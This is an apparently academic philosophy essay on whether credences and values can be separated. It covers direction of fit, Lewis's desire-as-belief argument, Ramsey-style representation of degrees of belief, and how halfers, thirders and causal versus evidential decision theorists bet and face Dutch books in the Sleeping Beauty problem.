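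Believing that a dog exists clearly differs from loving it, but that doesn't guarantee a sharp line between credence and value in every case. Carlsmith was tempted to merge the two notions when thinking about people who may have copies. In those cases it is hard to say how likely someone is to be one copy rather than another, and how much she cares about the others. She can't settle those questions by looking, as she could with a dog in a shed. The dog remark gives us a reason to look for a separate credence and value in such cases, but it doesn't show that only one pair will fit.

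### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually explain the differences between belief and love with a single idea, direction of fit. On this view, beliefs should change to match the world, while people try to change the world to match their desires.

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective's list says butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should change it.

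Anscombe was writing about intention and how we know what we are doing. Later philosophers, including Mark Platts in 1979, applied the contrast to belief and desire, which it suits because the two lists can contain the same words, and how people use each list makes it an instruction or a record.

Michael Smith, in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), tried to replace the metaphor with an account of what the two states do. When the woman sees that the dog isn't in the shed, a belief that it is there tends to disappear, while a desire that it be there tends to persist and disposes her to bring it back. Smith used this to argue that nobody acts without a desire, since having a goal means being disposed to make the world fit it, and on his account that disposition is a desire.

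As a description of what tends to happen, this test has exceptions on both sides. A man may keep believing that his lost dog is in the garden however often he looks, and a child who sees no puppy under the Christmas tree may stop wanting one. David Sobel and David Copp raised objections of this sort in 2001. The word "sees" is also ambiguous. If seeing that the dog isn't there includes believing it, the test uses belief to define belief. If it only means that the dog seems not to be there, the woman can reasonably keep believing that it is there, for example because she knows it likes to hide behind the lawnmower.

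We could handle the exceptions by saying that the man *ought* to give up his belief, while the child needn't give up her wish. But the obvious reason the man's attitude ought to follow the evidence is that it is a belief, so we haven't explained belief in other terms. That matters if we want a definition, but much less if we only want to know which of a person's attitudes new evidence should change.

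The idea needs adjusting before it applies to credences and utilities. A credence of 0.9 that the dog is in the shed doesn't become false when the shed turns out to be empty, although a lower credence would have been closer to the truth. And assigning a high utility to something needn't involve trying to change it. The woman may care a great deal whether the dog had a happy puppyhood, which nobody can now affect. The idea still applies as a rule about revision, since hearing a bark should change her credence but not her utilities for the outcomes. The calculation for the shed followed this rule, but her policy doesn't show it, because her sister has the same policy with different numbers.

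### Whether wanting something is believing it good

Some beliefs might come with desires, and beliefs about what is good are the most likely to. If wanting the dog to come home were just believing that its coming home would be good, we could describe a person's desires by listing some of her credences, without listing her values separately.

David Lewis opposed this view in *Desire as Belief* (1988), defending the Humean thesis that desire alone moves us, and that someone with no desires would never be more inclined to do one thing than another. He stated the opposing view in the language of decision theory and tried to refute it. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains his formulation. For every proposition there is a second, which we can read as saying that the first would be good, and a rational person desires the first exactly as much as she believes the second. Credences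 lie between 0 and 1, so we have to rescale her desires to the same range.

Lewis's first proof was complicated, and in 1996 he published a simpler one. An example shows how it works. A stray dog has turned up in the village, and the woman is unsure whether her neighbours will adopt it and whether it would be good if they did. She thinks the four combinations are equally likely, so her credence that adoption would be good is 1/2, and according to the thesis so is her desire for it.

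Someone reliable now tells her that at least one of these statements is true: "they will adopt it" and "it would be good if they did". This leaves three combinations, each with a probability of 1/3. Adoption would be good in two of them, so her credence that it would be good rises to 2/3, and so does her desire.

Then she hears that the neighbours have adopted the stray. Two equally likely combinations are left, and the adoption is good in one of them, so her credence that it is good and her desire for it should both be 1/2. But Lewis assumed that learning that something is true doesn't by itself change how desirable it is, so the adoption would have to be desirable both to degree 2/3 and to degree 1/2.

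More generally, the thesis requires that supposing something happens not change her credence that it would be good. Ordinary learning can break that condition even if it holds at the start. Hájek and Pettit add that requiring only near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because the gap can be large in either direction. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) shows further that the thesis holds only for agents who are opinionated or indifferent.

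Several replies dispute the assumption that learning something doesn't change its desirability. *Desire, expectation, and invariance* calls this assumption Invariance and argues that it conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. Desirability in that theory is the value of a piece of news, and what someone already knows is no longer news, so the standard form gives it a desirability of zero. Once the woman knows about the adoption, its desirability should be zero, whatever it was before. But the paper also refutes every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness, without using Invariance. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that the proof is unsound, because it needs an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false.

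Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies with a different thesis, that a rational person desires things to the degree of their *expected* goodness, and argues that it is consistent with decision theory. Suppose the woman thinks that the adoption, if it happens, is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or of 2. Its expected goodness is 6, but she needn't have any credence that matches that number. Broome thinks that Lewis and his opponents should both accept this thesis. If goodness is objective, her desires follow from her beliefs about it, but if "goodness" only means how much she values things, her desires are basic. The thesis is compatible with both views, so accepting it doesn't settle which is right.

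Hájek and Pettit suggest letting the second proposition change with the person's state of mind. If "it would be good" means something like "good by my present lights", the 2/3 and the 1/2 can be credences in different propositions, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis anticipated this suggestion and thought it too easy. If we may pick a new proposition for each state of mind, we need only find one whose probability happens to be the right number, and we have no reason to say that it is about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established theories in ethics already make "good" or "right" depend on the state of mind of the person judging. They may be right about those theories, but their version doesn't let us leave values out of the description, because we would have to know what a person values to know which proposition she believes.

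Lewis's proof therefore gives Carlsmith only a little support, since it rules out one exact equation and its key assumption is in dispute. A better defence of the dog remark against the idea that desire is belief is that the woman may think her neighbours' dog is healthier and better behaved than hers, and in every way as good a dog, without loving it. Even if wanting something is always a matter of judging it good, loving this dog rather than that one doesn't seem to be.

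### States that do both jobs

A bolder proposal is that some states are both beliefs and desires. Lewis thought it made no difference whether his opponents described their view this way or as a necessary connection between two states. J. E. J. Altham named these states "besires" in 1986. The usual example is a moral conviction. A man thinks he ought to visit a sick friend, and this one state is supposed to both represent the visit as right and move him to go.

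The usual objection is that conviction can remain when motivation is gone. When the man is depressed, he may be as sure as ever that he ought to go, yet feel no inclination to get out of his chair. If a single state produced both the conviction and the motivation, it would be odd for one to stop while the other continued. A defender can reply that the state is still there and depression only blocks its effect on motivation. That is possible, but the more often conviction survives without motivation, the less we gain by counting them as one state.

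Ruth Millikan described a more plausible kind of double state in "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995), named after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. A honeybee's dance reports the direction and distance of nectar and also directs other bees to fly there. Millikan argued that the dance does both as a single representation, rather than by joining a report to an instruction. An animal with a separate report would have to combine it with a separate goal before it could act, which a simple animal may be unable to do. She thought that people have such states too. Someone's intention to go to London on Friday guides her actions and also lets her make other plans on the assumption that she will be there.

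These states have two contents, whereas a besire has one. The man's besire represents only that visiting is right, and that representation moves him to visit. The dance means "the nectar is over there" as a report and "fly over there" as an instruction.

The card with the rule "bark, go; silence, stay" works like the bees' dance. A creature that ran entirely on such cards would have a policy, but no belief that we could distinguish from a desire. So the separation Carlsmith noticed is a fact about how some agents are built, and we would need evidence to say which ones.

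One kind of evidence is whether an agent uses the same information for different purposes. Because the woman believes the dog is in the shed, she goes there when she wants to see it, steers a nervous guest away from the shed, and gives the right answer when a child asks where the dog is. A long enough card could list all of these acts, but it would need an entry for every combination of hiding place and purpose. Ten possible hiding places and ten possible purposes would take a hundred entries, whereas ten beliefs, ten purposes and a rule for combining them would be enough. If she handles a new purpose correctly the first time, without anybody adding ten entries to the card, separate states are the better explanation. This supports the distinction more strongly than her introspection does.

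### Whether credences are more than summaries of choice

A belief can be a real state even if its *degree* only summarizes how someone chooses. People often find this view in Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926). Ramsey considered measuring the strength of a belief by the strength of the accompanying feeling, but rejected this because we have hardly any feelings about the things we take most for granted. He looked instead at how far a person is prepared to act on the belief.

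Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, sets out the central idea as a formula. For a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise,

credence = [*U*(ticket) − *U*($0)] / [*U*($1) − *U*($0)].

If the value of the ticket is nine-tenths of the way from the value of nothing to the value of a dollar, the credence is 0.9. Ramsey needed to measure the utilities without already knowing any credences. He looked for a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin landed heads. Suppose she prefers a cake to a bun, but doesn't mind whether she gets the cake on heads and the bun on tails or the reverse. Her credence in heads must then be 1/2, and he could use further gambles on the coin to measure the gaps between her other utilities.

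Elliott denies that Ramsey meant to reduce beliefs to bets. Ramsey called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", and he wrote as though the belief came first and helped to produce the preference. He also allowed that people can have incoherent credences, although his method only measures the credences of people whose preferences satisfy his axioms. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability*, is less sure, but agrees that Ramsey may have regarded credences as real mental states that we should understand through behaviour.

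Lyle Zynda, in "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000), showed how little we can learn from the formal results about what is in someone's head. If a person's choices fit a probability *P*, we can define a new measure of belief as 9*P* + 1, which runs from 1 for what she is sure is false to 10 for what she is sure is true. On this measure, the woman believes to degree 9.1 that the dog is in the shed and to degree 1.9 that the shed is empty. These add up to 11, so they aren't probabilities, even on a scale from 0 to 10. But she makes all the same choices if she weights each utility by her degree of belief minus 1. Going is then worth 8.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 3 = 54, and staying is still worth 0.

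One reply, which seems right, is that this is like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, where the numbers no longer add up in the same way but the temperature is the same. That protects the idea that she has some degree of belief, but it doesn't help anyone infer from her choices that her degrees of belief add up as probabilities do. Zynda argues that a theorem can show that we *may* describe her by a probability, but that we need something else to show that she has one.

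That something else could be how she reasons. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, takes up Ramsey's saying that beliefs are maps by which we steer. He imagines two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, who are each offered a choice of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year. The second pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004, which was the Red Sox. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that the second bet can't do worse, and takes it. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and also takes the second bet. Weatherson argues that what matters to belief is what each man starts from in his reasoning, which may not show in the bet he chooses.

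This is a good example of different states of mind leading to the same choice, but Sully and Mack don't have the same policy. Suppose Mack is 98% sure about 2004, and the only other team it might have been has no chance this year. If the first bet paid $59, he should prefer it, because the second is worth only 98% of $60 to him, or $58.80, if the Red Sox win. Sully would still take the second. Someone who believes only in policies can say that the two men differ only in what they would choose in cases like this. Weatherson would answer that they were already reasoning differently before anyone changed the prize, and that Mack's hesitation is some evidence of that.

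People who agree that credences are real still disagree about what they are. Eriksson and Hájek treat them as basic. Lennertz defends the view that they are thoughts about how strongly the evidence supports something. He considers an example that challenges this view, in which a mathematician tells Amy that her parcel has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true. Amy can't tell whether the statement is true, but she knows that her evidence supports the parcel's having arrived either completely or not at all. She might still reasonably be 50% confident that it has arrived. Lennertz replies that Amy can *accept* a probability of 50% as a guide to action without believing that it is correct. Whichever account is right, she may make the same decisions about waiting in for the parcel.

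### The monk who believes but doesn't prefer

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave the best-known argument against tying credences to preferences in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007). They imagined a Zen monk looking at a mountain across a valley. He is confident that it is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent among all things, so offering him bets wouldn't reveal his confidence. If such a monk is conceivable, they argued, then having credences can't consist in having preferences.

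If every outcome has a utility of 0 for him, any bet on Everest has an expected utility of 0 whether his credence is 0.9 or 0.1, so we can't infer his credence from his choices. One can object that nobody could be indifferent between an end to suffering and a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks there is no point in arguing about this, because the usual decision theories also allow people with ordinary preferences whose choices fit more than one set of credences.

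Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive notion, which we can explain by its connections with other notions but can't define in terms of them. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly suggests that an agent's anthropic beliefs may be primitive and justified by basic principles about what to believe. But treating degree of belief as primitive doesn't explain what makes a credence 0.6 rather than 0.5, or what it means for one person to be twice as confident as another. Elliott thinks the link with preferences is our best explanation of why such numbers make sense.

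Elliott accepts that the monk refutes the claim that a person's credences always follow from her preferences at the time, but he doubts that Ramsey, Savage or most of their successors held it. To show what a better version of the claim would look like, he imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who differ only in their credences. Asking what each would choose after learning something new wouldn't distinguish them, because both would still be indifferent. Asking which beliefs would be reasonable given their lives wouldn't either, because they have lived the same life and had the same evidence. Elliott instead holds their credences fixed and asks what each would prefer if he came to care about something.

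Suppose Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.9 and Zed's is 0.6. Both assign utility 1 to a prize, 0.9 to a smaller prize and 0 to nothing. Zee will be indifferent between getting the smaller prize for certain and getting the larger one if the mountain is Everest, while Zed will prefer the smaller prize. We can construct such a test for any two different credences, as long as the decision theory is close to expected utility and the agents could have the desires the test requires. In the sisters' case, if the woman's sister kept her credence of 0.1 but had the woman's utilities, going to the shed without listening first would be worth 0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 3 = −2 to her. She would stay in the house, whereas the woman would go to the shed.

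Elliott illustrates the method with a see-through robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Observers can work out what the robot would prefer for every combination of settings. Several combinations may produce the same preferences, but each belief setting produces its own pattern of preferences across all the desire settings, and that pattern identifies the belief. Elliott admits that people won't be so tidy. He proposes that a person has a certain credence if she is in the state that, in a typical, healthy human, comes closest to doing what that credence does.

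Elliott also accepts David Christensen's objection that confidence does more than guide choices. An athlete may perform badly because he doubts that he can win, and someone who is confident of being liked may make a better impression at a party. Elliott responds by giving the different effects different weights. In his toy model, the link with preferences has a weight of 3, two other roles have weights of 2 and 1, and a state needs a total of at least 4 to count as the belief. A state therefore needs the link with preferences and at least one of the other roles to qualify.

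To defend the heavy weighting, Elliott describes a child who has every reason to think there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there were one. He says that we attribute the belief that explains the behaviour, however badly it fits the evidence. But the child may be frightened without being confident, and if a werewolf came out, she might be as astonished as her parents. Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that in some cases we should say neither that a person has a belief nor that she lacks it, and this may be one of them.

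### What a defender of policies can still say

Elliott shows that we can explain credences through preferences and still allow for the monk. But this doesn't show that we can describe agents by their policies alone, because a policy specifies only what Zee does after each observation with the desires he has. Elliott also needs to know what Zee would do with desires he doesn't have, and for that we must be able to identify the state that stays the same while his desires change. In the robot, that state is the setting of a compartment that we can see. To identify it in a person, we would need a psychology that already distinguished beliefs from desires.

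A defender of policies could respond by listing more situations. The policy might include what each monk does after a blow to the head, or after he leaves the monastery and falls in love. Zee would then accept shorter odds on Everest than Zed would, and their policies would include this difference. But leaving the monastery might change a monk's beliefs as well as his desires. The longer policy specifies how he bets afterwards, and we can infer his old credence from those bets only if we assume that it didn't change when his desires did. That assumption relies on the distinction between belief and desire, which the defender wanted to do without.

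Behaviour could also include more than choices. Schwitzgebel equates believing something with being disposed to act *and react* in many ways, an approach that goes back to Gilbert Ryle. If the clouds parted and Everest wasn't there, Zee would be more surprised than Zed, even though neither would mind. On this view, believing in the dog and loving it are two sets of dispositions, and paw prints and empty sheds should change the first much more than the second. That explains the dog remark without any hidden numbers. But nobody chooses to be surprised, so surprise isn't part of a policy unless we explain anticipation as a kind of bet.

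The defender would be safest accepting that credences are real and claiming only that people can choose well without them. The monk is no objection to that claim, because no choice is better or worse for him than any other. The dog remark is no objection either, because a woman who believes her dog exists and loves it can still follow a card that mentions neither the belief nor the love.

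## Sleeping Beauty: different beliefs and decision theories, the same bets

Cases like Sleeping Beauty, where someone may make the same choice more than once without knowing it, tempted Carlsmith to merge the notions. Someone who knew exactly which bets Beauty would accept might still not know how likely she thinks heads is or which decision theory she follows.

### The experiment and the two answers

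Adam Elga presented the problem to philosophers in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, and nothing in the room shows what day it is. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

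Elga's answer was 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no more reason to think it was Monday than Tuesday, so "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin without changing the experiment, and a fair coin that hasn't been tossed has an even chance of landing heads. So "Monday and heads" is as likely as "Monday and tails", and all three possibilities get 1/3. Thirders add that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

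David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she already knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. On his view, the two tails possibilities get 1/4 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. Lewis accepted this odd result, but other halfers, called double-halfers, think her credence should stay at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

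Two general principles of anthropic reasoning support these answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers of a certain kind (your "reference class") in the actual world. The self-indication assumption also makes a world more likely in proportion to how many observers in it are in your situation. If the reference class is Beauty's wakings, self-sampling leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, because every waking in either world would look just like this one. Self-indication doubles the weight of tails, because tails has two such wakings, and so lowers the probability of heads to 1/3.

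Self-sampling doesn't always agree with the halfers, though. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but ring a bell on Tuesday if it landed heads. She wakes and hears no bell. A randomly chosen waking had a 1/2 chance of being quiet if the coin landed heads and was certain to be quiet if it landed tails, so self-sampling now gives heads a probability of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2), which is 1/3. A halfer who reasons this way has to accept that Beauty's credence in heads depends on whether, after heads, she would have slept through Tuesday or heard a bell.

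### Four Beauties and one bet

Now suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that wins her *x* dollars if the coin landed heads and costs her $10 if it landed tails. She expects to make the same choice every time, since she will have the same information and aims. Suppose also that all the money goes into one account, that she cares equally about both days' winnings, and that every dollar is worth the same to her. How large must *x* be for her to accept?

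A causal decision theorist considers only the effects of accepting now. If the coin landed tails, she will lose $10 by accepting, and she has no control over what she does on the other day. For a halfer, accepting is worth *x*/2 − 10/2, which is zero when *x* is $10. For a thirder, it is worth *x*/3 − (2/3) × 10, which is zero when *x* is $20.

An evidential decision theorist calculates her expected payoff conditional on accepting. If the coin landed tails and she accepts now, she almost certainly accepts on the other day too and loses $20 in total. A halfer therefore values accepting at *x*/2 − 20/2 and breaks even when *x* is $20. A thirder values it at *x*/3 − (2/3) × 20 and breaks even when *x* is $40.

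| Beauty | Break-even *x* if she cares about both days | Probability of heads the bet suggests | Break-even *x* if she cares only about today |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | $10 | 1/2 | $10 |
| CDT thirder | $20 | 1/3 | $20 |
| EDT halfer | $20 | 1/3 | $10 |
| EDT thirder | $40 | 1/5 | $20 |

The evidential thirder bets as if heads had a probability of 1/5, so Carlsmith calls her a "fifth-er". He points out that halfers who follow evidential decision theory sometimes bet this way too. In the version with the bell, self-sampling gives them a credence of 1/3, and they still count the loss on tails twice.

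We can also work out the best policy as of Sunday, when everybody agrees that the probability of heads is 1/2. A policy of accepting wins *x* on heads and loses $20 on tails, so it breaks even on average when *x* is $20. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both follow the best policy. The causal halfer would accept the bet when *x* is $15, which loses her an average of $2.50 per experiment. The evidential thirder would refuse it when *x* is $30, although accepting would earn her an average of $5.

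These figures depend on what Beauty cares about. Suppose she spends her winnings before she goes back to sleep, and on each day doesn't care how she fares on the other. An evidential decision theorist will still expect to accept on both days, but the other day's loss no longer matters to her. Both halfers now break even at $10 and both thirders at $20, so the break-even point depends on Beauty's credence and not on her decision theory.

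Judged on Sunday, the best policy now depends on how we combine Beauty's interests on different days. If we add her winnings together, the break-even is still $20. If we average them over the days she is awake, the loss on tails is only $10, and the break-even is $10.

She might also care a little about the other day. If she counts the other day's dollars at half their value, the evidential halfer breaks even at $15 and the evidential thirder at $30. So if we know only that Beauty breaks even at $20, she could be a causal thirder with any amount of concern for the other day, an evidential halfer with full concern, or an evidential thirder with none.

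Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, suggests removing this ambiguity by imagining a "myopic" Beauty, who gets her reward at once, in something like chocolate, and hardly cares about tomorrow. (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as what day it is.) He thinks her actions would then reflect her beliefs, but doubts that we would learn much more from her than from the original puzzle. We would also need to know beforehand that she was myopic, since an evidential halfer who cares about both days would also break even at $20.

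### What the bets hide and what explains them

Like the two sisters in the shed example, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer make the same choices because only the product of credence and utility matters. Write *P*(*w*) for Beauty's credence on Sunday in the way the coin lands, *N*(*w*) for the number of times she will wake if it lands that way, and *X*(*w*) for what one bet then pays. Both of them accept when the sum of

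*P*(*w*) × *N*(*w*) × *X*(*w*)

over heads and tails is positive. A thirder includes *N* in her credence, because tails has two wakings. An evidential decision theorist includes it in the payoff, because on tails she bets twice. The causal halfer leaves it out, and the evidential thirder counts it twice.

This favours talking about bets alone. "Demand at least $20" is good advice for a Beauty who cares about both days. Someone could work it out on Sunday from the coin's even chances, without deciding what she should believe on Monday. Armstrong's (2011) anthropic decision theory takes a similar approach.

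But someone who had only the break-even figures would find it hard to see why they are $10, $20, $20 and $40, or how they will change when Beauty stops caring about the other day. Two of the Beauties start at $20, but the evidential halfer then drops to $10 while the causal thirder stays at $20. We can predict this if we know their credences and decision theories. We could instead add the new figures to each Beauty's policy, but that would only record the difference without explaining it.

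It is also easy to mistake a thirder's bets for a thirder's beliefs. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that Beauty should maximise the growth rate of her wealth instead of the expected value of her bets, and that this makes her a thirder. Suppose she stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth on heads each time she wakes, and a win pays *b* times her stake. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + *bf* once, and tails multiplies it by 1 − *f* twice. The average logarithm of her growth is therefore

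½ log(1 + *bf*) + log(1 − *f*).

The best *f* is the one she would choose for a single bet on an event with probability 1/3. But the ½ in this formula is a halfer's credence, and the second term is larger only because she loses twice on tails. So the calculation is a good argument for betting as thirders do, and a halfer can accept it without changing her mind about the coin.

### Betting at one rate and expecting at another

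Carlsmith describes a halfer who does this. She thinks heads is 50% likely, but demands $20 because a copy of her that she cares about will be taking the same bet if the coin landed tails. She then leaves the room as confident of seeing heads as she would be after any other coin toss. He allows that this expectation may be wrong, but doesn't think her bets show that it is.

Carlsmith also considers an objection, which he answers only with "Maybe, maybe". Expecting may itself be a kind of bet, which both copies make. When she leaves the room and sees the coin, she will feel slightly pleased or disappointed, and she should want both copies to have accurate beliefs, just as she wants both to have money. If so, she can't "bet for two, but expect for one".

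We can make the objection precise with the Brier score, which measures the inaccuracy of a credence by squaring its distance from the truth. The truth counts as 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. If Beauty's credence in heads is *p*, she scores (1 − *p*)² on heads and *p*² at each waking on tails. Adding up the scores from all her wakings, her expected inaccuracy is

½(1 − *p*)² + ½ × 2*p*²,

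which is lowest when *p* is 1/3. If we average the scores on tails instead of adding them, the 2 disappears and the best *p* is 1/2. In "Putting a Value on Beauty" (2010), the philosopher Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should use the total and evidential decision theorists the average. So wanting both copies to be accurate doesn't by itself show that the halfer is wrong, because we still have to decide whether being wrong twice about one coin is twice as bad.

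A reader of Carlsmith's essay was suspicious of a special kind of credence that evidential decision theorists would be silly to bet with. Carlsmith replied that the case for 1/3 doesn't rely on bets or on evidential decision theory. If Beauty were going to wake on both days however the coin landed, she should give each of the four combinations of day and coin 1/4. If she then learned that the combination wasn't heads and Tuesday, she should give the remaining three 1/3 each. She could accept this argument about evidence and then bet however her decision theory recommended.

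Sensible betting odds can also differ from credences when nobody disputes the credences. Rees's *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* discusses a puzzle by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which three people wear hats, each equally likely to be black or white. The probability that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so before the lights go on, the group buys a £3 ticket that pays £4 if they aren't. Once the lights are on, anyone who sees two matching hats knows that the payout depends on her own hat, so her credence that the ticket will pay is 1/2 and it seems to be worth £2. If the hats differ, exactly one person sees two matching hats. If they all match, all three people do. A bookmaker who offers £2 for the ticket will therefore always find a seller, and the group will always lose £1.

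The person who sees two matching hats is right to have a credence of 1/2. But she should ask for £3, because if the hats all match, the others will also offer to sell, and the bookmaker may not buy from her. Given that he does buy from her, the probability that the hats differ is 3/4. Rees points out that if we based decision theory on betting odds instead of credences, we would often have to find the most profitable decision in such cases before we could work out the right odds.

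### Beauty and the bookmaker

Philosophers have used Dutch books to try to settle what Beauty should believe. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004, and Briggs later constructed another against thirders who follow evidential decision theory. In both, the bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another each time Beauty wakes.

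| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Hitchcock's waking bet | +$10 | −$10, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Briggs's waking bet | −$20 | +$5, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

On Sunday both first bets are fair. On waking, a causal halfer also considers Hitchcock's second bet fair. An evidential thirder considers Briggs's second bet fair, because (1/3) × (−20) + (2/3) × 10 = 0. The bookmaker can add a few cents to each bet to make sure they accept.

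The bookmaker mustn't use information that Beauty lacks. If he offered the second bet only on Mondays, for example, she could infer from the offer what day it was. Hitchcock solved this by having the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same memory loss.

Arntzenius had already seen in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002) that a bet like Hitchcock's would trap a halfer only if she followed causal decision theory. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory expects to lose $20 on tails, so she values the second bet at (10 − 20)/2, or −$5, and refuses it. Arntzenius compared Beauty's situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does.

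*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* makes a similar comparison. In its example, you and a clone each have a box, and opening yours improves your prospects whatever the clone does. But if you both open your boxes, you each have an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $80, an average loss of $10. If neither of you opens a box, you lose nothing. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving yours closed, because you can be confident that the clone will do what you do. A causal halfer who loses money to Hitchcock's bookmaker can therefore give the same reply as two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, that the choice was rational and the set-up penalizes it.

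Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books, because they accept exactly the bets for which the sum of *P* × *N* × *X* is positive. The proof pairs each of them with an imaginary person who bets only once in each world, at stakes adjusted for the number of wakings. An older theorem shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against such a person if she updates by Bayes' rule. Briggs assumes that Beauty is sure to bet the same way whenever she has the same information, and that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin and has no effects besides the payoff.

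So if Dutch books are a good guide to belief, what Beauty should believe about the coin depends on her decision theory. Briggs acknowledged that this mixes practical and epistemic rationality, but pointed out that familiar arguments for having probabilities at all do the same.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) tries to break the symmetry by giving a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalised version of the experiment. It combines this with Briggs's Dutch book to argue for halfing on decision-theoretic grounds alone. Combined with Hitchcock's instead, the new Dutch book becomes an argument against causal decision theory, whatever Beauty's credence.

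### Coloured rooms

Briggs did find a reason to prefer thirding that doesn't depend on bets. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees a sheet of coloured paper whenever she wakes. A die roll decides whether it will be red on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the reverse. If she sees red, then of the four equally likely combinations of coin and die, she can rule out only heads with blue on Monday. The coin landed heads in one of the remaining three, so on the version of halfing that Briggs considers, her credence in heads drops to 1/3. Seeing blue would have had the same effect. A thirder's credence is 1/3 with or without the paper, which seems more sensible, since the colour has nothing to do with the coin.

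The coloured paper also changes the evidential halfer's bets. If she expects to choose the same way whichever colour she sees, she still counts the loss on tails twice, but her credence in heads is now 1/3, so her break-even *x* rises from $20 to $40.

Some halfers reject the calculation that gives them 1/3 in this case. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) therefore uses a variant where halfers and thirders should have the same credences. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and in two of them the second coin landed on "opposite".

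Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a $20 bet that pays $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Then, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a $24 bet that pays $33 if that coin landed on "opposite". If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 however the coins land.

A causal decision theorist refuses the second bet, because its expected payout is (2/3) × $33 = $22, less than its $24 price. An evidential decision theorist in a white room reasons that if she accepts there, she would also accept in a black room. She will then win $9 twice if the coin landed on "opposite" and lose $24 once if it landed on "grey". Her expected gain is (2/3) × $18 − (1/3) × $24 = $4, so she accepts.

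Conitzer attributes her mistake to a biased selection of cases. She counts what she would win in black rooms when the coin landed on "opposite", but being in a white room rules out the one case where she would accept in a black room and lose. Briggs's proof doesn't cover this because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

An evidential decision theorist could escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer allows that this might be reasonable if a brain scan had shown that separate parts of her brain make decisions in the two rooms. But a scan might equally show that the colour makes no difference to her, and then the denial would be unreasonable. So even in this example, where credences in the coin are not in dispute, refusing the second bet doesn't prove that Beauty follows causal decision theory, because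 she may follow evidential decision theory and have an unusual belief about her brain.

The trick doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account, one waking only in white rooms and the other only in black. If both follow evidential decision theory, they lose the same $2. He admits that two people are less clearly irrational if a bookmaker can exploit them jointly, though these two want exactly the same thing.

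### When the right beliefs lose money

Conitzer also proved a more general result in favour of thirders. He calls a decision problem additive if Beauty's choice at one waking doesn't affect how often she wakes or what she knows later, and if her total payoff is the sum of what each choice contributes. In every such problem, a causal thirder maximises her expected total as judged on Sunday. This is because her credence in being at a given waking is proportional to the Sunday probability of the coin landing the way that leads to it, and the expected total weights that waking's contribution by the same probability.

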